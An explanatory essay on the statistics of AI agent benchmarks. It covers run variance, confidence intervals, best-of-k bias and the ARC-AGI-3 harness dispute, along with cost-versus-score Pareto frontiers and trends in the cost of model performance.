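A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs from the same starting position soon diverge. In a long run, an early difference affects every later situation. For example, an agent might find a supplier that charges $4 an item in one run but settle for $5 in another. In the invented breakdown of the $63,000 estimate, that extra dollar reduced the final balance by one-quarter. The actual loss could be greater, because the agent would also have less cash for its next order.

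Giving every run the same seed removes only the luck that comes from the game. Zang's football simulator replays a season identically if the agent makes the same moves, but a model may choose different moves the next time. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this remaining luck by running one model five times through the same 20 programming scenarios. The model completed about 39 steps on average, and the five averages agreed only to within six or seven steps. Since each average covered 20 scenarios, results for single scenarios probably varied much more.

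### A 95% interval from five runs

Suppose five runs of a model on Vending-Bench 2 finish with $5,900, $7,300, $8,200, $8,700 and $9,900. The mean is $8,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from the mean, is about $1,500.

The mean is less uncertain than any single run, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, which here is 1,500/√5, or $671. To get a 95% interval, the tester multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on the number of runs. For five runs it is 2.776:

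8,000 ± 2.776 × 671 ≈ 8,000 ± 1,860

The interval therefore runs from about $6,140 to $9,860. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true average. The factor would be 1.96 with a very large number of runs, but it is higher here because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

A difference between two models is more uncertain than either mean, because luck can push the means in opposite directions. If both models have five runs and a standard deviation of $1,500, the margin for the difference is

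2.306 × √(1,500²/5 + 1,500²/5) ≈ 2,190.

By this measure, Astra's lead over Sol could easily be luck, and so could Claude Opus 5's $245 lead over Claude Opus 4.7's record. Astra's $4,333 lead over Claude Opus 5 is probably real. But these conclusions assume a standard deviation of $1,500. If the true figure were $3,000, the margin would be about $4,380, slightly more than even the largest of these leads. At $1,500, testers would need about 16 runs of each model to bring the margin below the gap between Astra and Sol.

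Two models' mean scores can differ by more than the margin of error on the difference even when their separate intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap is too strict. If two means are $3,000 apart and each has a margin of ±$1,860, their intervals overlap, but the difference is still larger than its own margin of $2,190.

Testers can also reduce the margin by pairing runs, as Zang did. They run both models on the same seeds and subtract one model's score from the other's for each seed, which removes the effect of a difficult seed that lowers both scores. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores, five pairs would cut the margin from $2,190 to about $1,180. Pairing helps much less when most of the variation comes from the models' own choices. With a correlation below about 0.3, five pairs would give a slightly wider margin than ten unpaired runs.

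### The mean, the median and the worst run

If the weakest of the five runs had gone bankrupt and finished with nothing instead of $5,900, the mean would have fallen to $6,820, but the median, or middle result, would have stayed at $8,200. The margin around the mean would have grown from $1,860 to about $4,870. Even that margin would be unreliable, because the calculation assumes that scores are spread fairly evenly around the mean.

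The mean is the right figure for someone who would run many such businesses, since it determines their total profit. The median describes a typical run better, but it may not reflect bankruptcies if fewer than half the runs fail. Someone about to run a single shop with money they can't afford to lose should look at the worst run.

The worst runs of different models are comparable only if each model had the same number of runs. If a model goes bankrupt one time in ten, a tester has a 41% chance of seeing this at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in 20. More runs would therefore make the same model look more dangerous.

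### Reporting the best of several attempts

Some reports give only a model's best run, which is usually a lucky one. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected gap between the best run and the model's average depends on the number of runs.

| Runs | Expected best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best run if the mean is $8,000 and the standard deviation $1,500 |
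|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $8,850 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $9,740 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $10,310 |

A company that reported the best of ten runs would appear about $2,300 ahead of a rival that reported the mean for an identical model. Reporting the best of several runs also favours erratic agents. An agent with a mean of $7,500 and a standard deviation of $2,500 would have an expected best of five of about $10,400. The steadier agent in the table earns more on average, but its expected best of five is lower, at $9,740.

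Comparing one model's best-of-several score with another's average can also mislead on pass/fail tasks. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), agents attempted each of 45 bug-repair tasks four times. Using the OpenCode harness, MiniMax M3 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts and solved 82.2% of the tasks at least once. Kimi K2.7's rates were 48.9% and 66.7%. Comparing Kimi's 66.7% with MiniMax's 62.8% would make Kimi look better, even though it scored lower on both measures.

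Best-of-k is still a fair measure when the user can recognise a good attempt. For example, a programmer with reliable tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes. It is less suitable for a task like running a shop for a year, because the shopkeeper can't repeat the year and keep the most profitable one.

Leaderboards that show each model's best result across several settings have the same bias. If two settings are equally good and each is run once, the better result will be about 0.56 standard deviations too high on average. With six settings the excess is 1.27, so a model with six reasoning-effort levels has an advantage over a model with one. EBR-bench has a small version of this bias in every score because it counts the better of the last two playthroughs. Some settings really are better, so it is sensible to choose among them. Testers can avoid the bias by choosing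 the setting first, then running it again on new seeds and reporting only the new results.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Changing the harness can move a score far more than chance does. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The benchmark is not open-ended, because its score cannot exceed 100%, but an agent still has to make many decisions that depend on earlier ones.

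The agent plays a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. It has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan a route to that goal through several levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

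The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's number of actions with this baseline. Completing a level by trying everything earns little credit, and Particle News describes the penalty for wandering as heavy. Agents don't see their score or how the testers calculate it.

A score of 100% is higher than most people would get. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

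Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at launch, with 0.37%, according to Particle News. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 also solved five games no model had solved before. In early September, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

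| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between actions. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes and has to rebuild the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form the testers can't read, and compacts the history when it grows long.

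The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels. The harness gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Effort changed scores a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapter still beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

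In the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so the table can't show whether this was luck or a real effect. Choosing the best effort level made little difference to the adapter figure, since the six scores average 98.3%.

The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other models when all use the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% shows how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9%. Many news reports set that score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did so without mentioning the difference in harness.

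Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is much fairer, and still shows an eightfold rise. But the Standard harness may not have stayed the same. In July, OpenAI described a version that dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long, whereas in ARC Prize's September description, the model's notes last for the whole game. If ARC Prize changed how notes worked, part of the rise came from that change.

### Newer results on ARC-AGI-3

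ARC Prize's November 2026 results list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, so readers can't treat it as a record of progress under constant conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, separates some of the newest scores by harness.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
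|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |

Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Its 97.7% in ARC Prize's list must therefore come from another condition, presumably the adapter. If so, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness and loses by two with the adapter. The two-point gap could easily be luck if each score comes from a single run. The adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they are little help in telling which of these models is best, while the Standard scores still differ widely.

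### Controlled studies of harness choice

Coding harnesses differ in many ways besides memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of their source code, found that they give the model anywhere from zero to 35 tools. They also differ in whether they pass on the full history or condense it, and in whether the model directs the work or follows fixed steps. Researchers measure how much such choices matter by running the same models on the same tasks in several harnesses.

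StaminaBench tests how long an agent can keep changing a program without breaking it. The agent first builds a small web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 requests, each containing five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. Automatic tests check the server after each request. If the server fails, the agent sees the errors and gets two more attempts, and the run ends if both fail. The score is the number of turns passed, counting the initial build.

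Sobal and colleagues tested seven open models, each in three or four of six harnesses, on the same 20 scenarios. For the stronger models, the best harness gave a score up to six times as high as the worst. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns with OpenCode but 15.1 with Mini-SWE, which gives the model only a command line. That drop is far larger than the six or seven turns by which repeated runs varied. Qwen3.5-122B led on Mini-SWE with 33.1 turns, so the ranking appears to change with the harness, but neither its lead there nor GLM-5's lead over it on OpenCode was statistically significant.

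Some low scores came from faults in the harness. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and that error makes every later request fail. This ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios. On a leaderboard that named only the model, those failures would have counted as GLM-5's.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences in success. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, each ran in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per attempt. The prompts were almost identical across the harnesses. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%, and switching harness changed a model's rate by at most eight points, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The 95% interval for the eight-point difference runs from zero to 18 points, and the smaller differences could all be noise.

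With 50 tasks, each solved task adds two percentage points to the pass rate, so small discrepancies matter. In the paper's breakdown of failures, four of the six totals for solved tasks are one or two tasks lower than the pass rates imply. This mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion that the differences are small, but it is another reason not to rank the three harnesses by pass rate.

The two studies probably disagree because their runs differ in length. In StaminaBench, one unrepaired failure ends the run, so small differences in reliability produce large differences in score. If the run had no limit, an agent with a 98% chance of passing each turn would pass 49 turns on average before failing, while an agent with a 94% chance would pass about 16. Long runs also depend more on how the harness handles old messages, which hardly matters in a 15-minute task. The size of harness effects in short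 coding tests is therefore a poor guide to their size in open-ended games.

The results from Zang's football league fall between those of these studies. For both DeepSeek models he tested, three coding harnesses, including a deliberately minimal one, beat a simple harness with no memory between decisions. The gains ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations of a simple rule's scores, while switching between the two models changed results by less than 0.1. For the larger model, two of the three gains were less than twice their standard error and could be due to chance. The two DeepSeek models are also closely related, so the results don't show that harnesses generally matter more than models. Across all four models in the simple harness, the full-management scores differed by 0.68.

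### One common harness or each provider's own

ARC Prize argues for a common harness because it lets people compare models from different companies consistently. If two models have the same tools, memory and limits, any difference between their scores that isn't due to chance must come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only the Standard harness.

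OpenAI objects that a generic harness can remove something a model needs. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out each game anew after every action because the harness discarded its private reasoning. When they kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex use both settings, so the higher score is closer to what users would get.

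OpenAI ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also published only the combined effect of the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large gain from the same kind of change, which makes the main claim credible.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's result by defending its standardised set-up as the fair way to compare companies. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features that Claude's interface had. If it had, the models were not tested on equal terms even with the common harness.

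OpenAI has the better argument about what a score represents. A common harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can suit one model better than another. If a model is trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, its score will drop more when the harness removes that reasoning. The Standard harness therefore partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a real skill but one that most users depend on less. The human players behind the baseline also kept their thoughts between moves, so the adapter allows a fairer comparison between models and people.

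Native harnesses can also make models hard to compare. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs in interactive software, runs each model in its own company's harness if one exists, and otherwise in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of tasks with Cursor, while Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra with Codex both passed 56.5%. Grok's 2.5-point lead might come from the model, from Cursor or from luck.

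A company's own harness may not be the best one for its model. In StaminaBench, both Qwen models did significantly worse in Alibaba's QwenCode than in OpenCode. *When Agents Fail* found that no harness was best for every model. Of the four models it compared across harnesses, two did best in Codex and two in OpenCode.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, which is the best solution when testers can afford it. If the same model leads on both, readers can be more confident that it is better. If the order changes, as it seems to for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a developer choosing a model should give more weight to the score from the set-up closest to their own.

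### What a report should state

The right-hand column shows how a tester might report the invented Vending-Bench result.

| Item | What readers need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The number of runs, including any that failed or that testers left out | Five, none left out |
| Seeds | Whether every model played the same worlds | Seeds 1 to 5 for every model |
| Interval | The uncertainty of the mean, and preferably every score | $8,000, with a 95% interval of $6,140 to $9,860 |
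| Harness | Its name, version and tools | Version 2.1, with email, search and notes |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether testers chose it before seeing the scores | High, chosen in advance |
| Context | What the model keeps, and when compaction starts | Reasoning kept, compaction at 150,000 tokens |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps, tokens and money | 6,000 messages, no time limit |

Sobal and colleagues list the exact version of every harness they used, which matters because a bug like the one in OpenHands may disappear in the next release. Vats and Golev warn that the services testers use to reach a model can also change its default settings or version between runs. The dates of the runs are therefore useful too.

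The context settings need the same detail, since changing the compaction threshold on EBR-bench helped one model and hurt another. Even a single line of text in the harness can matter. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes adding a count of the commands used so far, because without it agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The paper also reports that both of its harnesses stopped after 40 minutes but only one had limits of 120 commands and $5 per turn, which shows readers that agents in the other had more room to explore.

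Technical failures need to be counted separately from a model's mistakes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks a task as incorrect when a model produces no complete output, so a lost connection could lower the score in the same way as a failure to understand a game.

The stated budget should also match the one the testers used. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but the cheapest of its 12 listed results for Astra cost $17,332. ARC Prize may have made an exception or not yet updated the policy, but a developer who followed the published limit could not have reproduced the scores.

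## Reading a plot of cost against performance

Anyone with bills as large as ARC Prize's will want to know whether a cheaper model would have scored nearly as well. Testers often answer this with a plot that has cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Each point is one agent, meaning a model in a particular harness at a particular reasoning effort. The following example uses six invented agents.

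| Agent | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40 |
| B | $2 | 55 |
| C | $4 | 54 |
| F | $5 | 60 |
| D | $8 | 70 |
| E | $20 | 72 |

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and score and better on at least one. B dominates C because it costs $2 less and scores a point more. A user who cares only about cost and score has no reason to choose C. No agent dominates A, B, F, D or E, so these five make up the Pareto frontier.

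An agent can dominate another with the same score by costing less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 on its general index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so Astra dominated it. All of Astra's effort levels were on the frontier, starting with the low setting at $0.82, so any of them could be a reasonable choice, depending on how much a user wanted to spend.

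### Mixing two agents

F is on the frontier, but a user could get a higher average score for the same cost by splitting tasks between B and D. Sending half the tasks to each would cost an average of $5 a task and score an average of 62.5. F also costs $5 a task but scores 60. For this reason, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) joins the agents on its frontier with straight lines and leaves out any agent below a line. F lies below the line from B to D, so this method would leave it out.

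Mixing works only when there are many separate tasks and the user cares about the average. A year of running a shop is a single run, so a user who tossed a coin between B and D would get either 55 points for $2 or 70 points for $8, never the average of 62.5 points for $5. Someone with $5 to spend could not afford D and would do best with F. If B ran the shop for six months and D then took over, D would inherit B's stock, suppliers and mistakes, so testers would have to measure the combination as a new agent.

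### The price of one more point

Moving from B to D costs $6 more and gains 15 points, or $0.40 a point. Moving from D to E costs $12 more and gains two points, or $6 a point. The best agent therefore depends on how much a point is worth to the user.

| Value of one point | Best agent |
|---|---|
| Less than $0.07 | A |
| $0.07 to $0.40 | B |
| $0.40 to $6 | D |
| More than $6 | E |

F never appears in the table because it beats B only if a point is worth more than $0.60 and beats D only if a point is worth less than $0.30, which can't both be true.

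Dividing each score by its cost nearly always favours the cheapest agent, so it is not a reliable shortcut for choosing one. A scores 40 points per dollar and D scores fewer than nine, but that comparison doesn't help someone who needs 70 points. An agent that scored one point for one cent would rank above both, at 100 points per dollar.

In ALE-Bench, the ALE-Agent harness scored 681 points more than simple revision with the same Gemini model and cost about $89 more per problem, or about 13 cents per extra point. A delivery company that would use the resulting route planner every day might think that cheap, while a student practising for a contest might not.

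### What the cost axis may include

Two testers can run the same agent on the same tasks and report different costs. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* bases cost on the current list price of every token, including discounts for cached tokens and charges for storing them. It leaves out subscriptions, infrastructure and the time people spend supervising the agent. List prices suit a public plot because anyone can check them, but a company with a subscription or a negotiated discount may pay much less.

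The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost only about 15% more per coding task at maximum effort, because it used a third as many tokens.

Cached tokens strongly affect the cost of long runs, because an agent sends much of the same history to the model at every step and the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of bug repairs, reports that at low effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost at Kimi K3's list prices. Output was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. Ignoring the discount would have overstated the bill by a factor of about 3.4.

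Providers also change these discounts. Willison notes that a newer OpenAI model costs $0.40 per million cached tokens, down from $1 for its predecessor. A cut of that size would lower the Kimi bill by about 16% even if the agent did exactly the same work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also doubles its input price for requests longer than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price stays the same. Compacting the history earlier could therefore save more money on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's.

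A cost figure should include any subagents. If the head agent hands most of the work to four subagents, counting only the head agent's tokens makes the run look much cheaper than it was.

Reported costs also often leave out failed runs. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, averages the cost of each task's completed attempts and then averages across tasks. It excludes attempts that ended in a technical error and tasks with no completed attempt. Suppose an agent completes eight attempts at $5 each and crashes twice after spending $10 each time. Its cost by this method is $5 per attempt, but the user has paid $60 for eight results, or $7.50 each. The exclusion is reasonable if the tester's equipment caused the crashes, but if the agent's harness caused them, the user will probably have to pay for them too.

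A faster model isn't always much cheaper. In Orlanski's comparison of coding models, GPT-5.3 Codex took 7.5 minutes for each stage of a task and its predecessor took 16.2, but the newer model was only 2% cheaper. A plot of cost against score would place the two models close together and leave out the difference in speed, which many users would notice first.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of tuning an agent, paid before the first run, from the variable cost of each use. On a set of research questions, tuning the prompts cut GPT-3.5's variable cost by 53%, and the saving covered the cost of tuning after about 1,350 tasks. The AutoHarness programs are a more extreme case, because they went through many rounds of revision but then cost almost nothing to run.

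Kapoor and colleagues advise testers to publish token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

### MirrorCode and runs that last for days

Coding benchmarks usually stop an agent after it has spent about $1 to $10 on a task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, which allows far more spending. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The task is not open-ended, but its runs are long enough to show what sustained work costs.

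Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, that work would cost between $8,000 and $68,000. Even the lower figure is about 30 times the cost of the run. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the best versions failed one test out of 2,001 and the $251 excludes the cost of checking the code. The model may also have seen gotree's public code in training.

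A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. That is about $6 an hour, compared with $18 an hour for gotree, so a run's length is a poor guide to its cost. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, so the $2,600 run probably left the program unfinished. Even when models fail a task, though, they often pass at least 90% of the tests.

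The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, the highest score on the benchmark, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Opus 4.7 therefore almost certainly solves more tasks than Opus 4.1 at a lower cost. GPT-5.5 solved 44%, but someone who needed only the simpler programs might have been better off with the cheaper GPT-5.

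### Time limits and spending caps

Under a time limit such as RuneBench's, being slow lowers a model's score instead of raising its cost. A model that takes twice as long over equally good decisions would reach the same score later if there were no limit, but under the limit it takes half as many actions, so its point moves down the plot. The point may also move left, since the model has used fewer tokens when time runs out. A reader could easily mistake a good but slow model for a cheap and weak one.

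A spending cap hides what a model would have achieved with more money. If testers stopped E after $10, it might have only 58 points, and D would appear to dominate it. Epoch AI's early results from MirrorCode showed signs of this. *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) reports that models were still making progress on the harder tasks when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt a whole programming language with a larger budget.

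The limits on MirrorCode have since changed. The original paper set no time limit and allowed one billion tokens per attempt on all but the large programs. The leaderboard now allows ten billion tokens but only seven days, which would have ended the 19-day run just over a third of the way through. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, partly because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs.

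In an open-ended game, testers can show whether the spending cap limited the score by recording the score at several points during the run. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, more money would probably have helped. But the score at $5 in a $20 run is not a fair estimate of what the agent would earn with a $5 budget. An agent that expects to spend $20 may still be building its boat at $5, while one with only $5 would have started fishing sooner.

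### Changing the scale of an axis

The most expensive agent on a plot may cost 100 times as much as the cheapest, so testers often use a logarithmic cost axis, on which every doubling of cost takes up the same width. This doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on which agent costs less and which scores more, but it moves the place where the curve appears to bend. On an ordinary axis from $1 to $20, D sits 37% of the way across, and the curve is almost flat for the rest of the plot. On a logarithmic axis, D sits 69% of the way across, so the gains seem to last much longer. On both axes, each extra point of score costs $0.40 between B and D and $6 after D.

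A logarithmic axis also makes it harder to judge mixtures by eye. On this axis, $4 is halfway between $2 and $8, so a straight line from B to D passes through 62.5 points at $4. A mixture costing $4 would send two-thirds of the tasks to B and one-third to D, and would average 60 points. An agent that scored 61 for $4 would therefore beat the mixture, even though it would lie below the line.

Straight lines on these plots can also make progress look cheaper than it is. Epoch AI discusses a chart in which 100 times as much inference compute raises a model's score from around 20% to around 80%. If the line is straight on a logarithmic cost axis, reaching about 50% takes ten times the original spending, and reaching 80% takes 100 times. The second 30 points therefore cost ten times as much as the first 30, although the slope is the same.

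### Error bars on the frontier

Small differences in score can decide which agents are on the frontier. Suppose the scores in the invented example are the true averages, but each measurement has a standard error of two points. If testers repeated the experiment, C would outscore B about 36% of the time and join the frontier. E would score below D about 24% of the time and drop off it. The positions of A, B and D are much less likely to change because they are far apart.

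Kapoor and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by removing an agent only if another was significantly better on both cost and score. By that rule C would stay, because a one-point difference is well within the noise. The rule avoids discarding good agents, but it can leave so many on the frontier that the plot is little help in choosing one. Testers could instead resample their runs many times and report how often each agent is on the frontier.

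The expensive end of a plot often has the least reliable scores, because testers can afford fewer repeats there. Five runs like the 19-day one would cost $13,000. Buyers also waste the most money when they wrongly choose an expensive agent. Lucky results tend to end up on the frontier, for the same reason that the best of several runs is often a lucky one.

### Axes that count attempts differently

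The data company Snowflake built the SnowPR benchmark from 65 changes its engineers made to its own code. Snowflake tested Claude Opus 5 in four harnesses and Claude Haiku 5.5 in three, with three attempts at each task. The vertical axis of its main plot is pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts, but the horizontal axis is the cost of only one attempt.

The best agent solved 62 tasks, or 95%, but this took three attempts per task, and the plotted cost covers only one. Tripling every cost would correct the prices and keep the same agents on the frontier. However, a user with reliable tests would stop after the first success, so the correction would differ between agents. The following example uses two invented agents, each with a fixed chance of success on every task and attempt.

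| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 50% | 80% |
| Pass@3 | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| Average attempts, stopping at the first success or after three | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| Average cost per task | $1.75 | $1.49 |

On a plot like Snowflake's, G costs less and H performs better, so both are on the frontier. When the user stops at the first success, H both costs less and performs better, so G is no longer on the frontier.

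Users who can't recognise a good attempt need a different measure. For a separate benchmark of data-engineering tasks, Snowflake reports pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, and pass^3, which measures consistency across three attempts. If pass^3 counts only tasks solved on all three attempts, G would score 12.5% and H 51%.

The cost axis of SnowPR's plot has a break between $0.35 and $1, so the distance between the cheap and expensive agents doesn't reflect the difference in their costs. The winning agent ran in Snowflake's own harness, which the company tests with SnowPR. Snowflake's engineers may have fixed problems in it that nobody had looked for in the rival harnesses.

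### From AI Agents That Matter to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that a score reported without its cost can't show whether an agent is well designed, because a tester can often raise the score by trying again. They compared three elaborate agents with simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Two of the alternatives retried a failed problem up to five times, one of them with increasing randomness. Another started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only when the program failed its example tests.

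Retrying with increasing randomness did about as well as the best elaborate agent. The elaborate agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than retrying, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much. The agents' designers had attributed the high scores to features such as planning and reflection without checking what retrying alone would achieve. Those models are long out of date and the problems were easy, but the argument still applies to open-ended games. A fair test of an expensive harness compares it with a simple one that spends the same amount.

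The best horizontal axis may depend on what the plot is for. Buyers need the current price, but researchers who study how models improve need a measure that stays the same when a company cuts its prices. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues did not want dollars on every plot.

The following year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier with a low score, as A is in the invented example, so this doesn't mean that Gemini 2.0 Flash was a strong model.

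The harness affected costs as much as the model did. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The unit on the horizontal axis also matters, because changing from dollars to tokens can reorder the agents, while switching to a logarithmic scale cannot. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the axis showed tokens, but in only one when it showed dollars.

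The leaderboard's best-known finding is that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy at greater cost in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract claims that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. If effort had made no difference, accuracy would still have been lower at higher effort in about half the comparisons by chance, and ties would have added to that count. The result is therefore good evidence that extra effort often failed to improve accuracy, but weak evidence that it reduced it. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 tokens of thinking. Astra's results a year later, with every effort level on the frontier, suggest that newer models can make better use of the extra tokens.

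Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the leaderboard's web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. A frontier can include only agents that have been tested, so it may leave out some that were too expensive to run.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of the best available score rises. Suppose that a year after the invented test, every agent costs a tenth as much to run, so D's 70 points cost $0.80 instead of $8. A company also releases a new agent that uses much more computing and scores 85 points for $60. The best available score a year earlier cost $20. On the plot, the old frontier has moved left and a new point has appeared at the top right.

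Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in real data. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. They then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

Here *s* is the score as a fraction of the maximum and *t* is time in years. The value of *c* shows how quickly the cost changes at a fixed score. The table gives the results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

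| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean that the cost had risen, so the SWE-bench figure could reflect no progress. It comes from only 13 data points, which is unfortunate because bug repair is the closest of the three to the long runs of a coding agent.

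Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of between three and 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if computing becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Using models on the cost frontier, they also estimate that about half the improvement on the science questions was associated with higher spending. Among the seven models that set records, adjusting for cost did not change the trend, though seven is a very small sample.

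Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from better models that entered the market at similar prices. Two months accounted for half of it, and there was no clear fall between January and July 2026.

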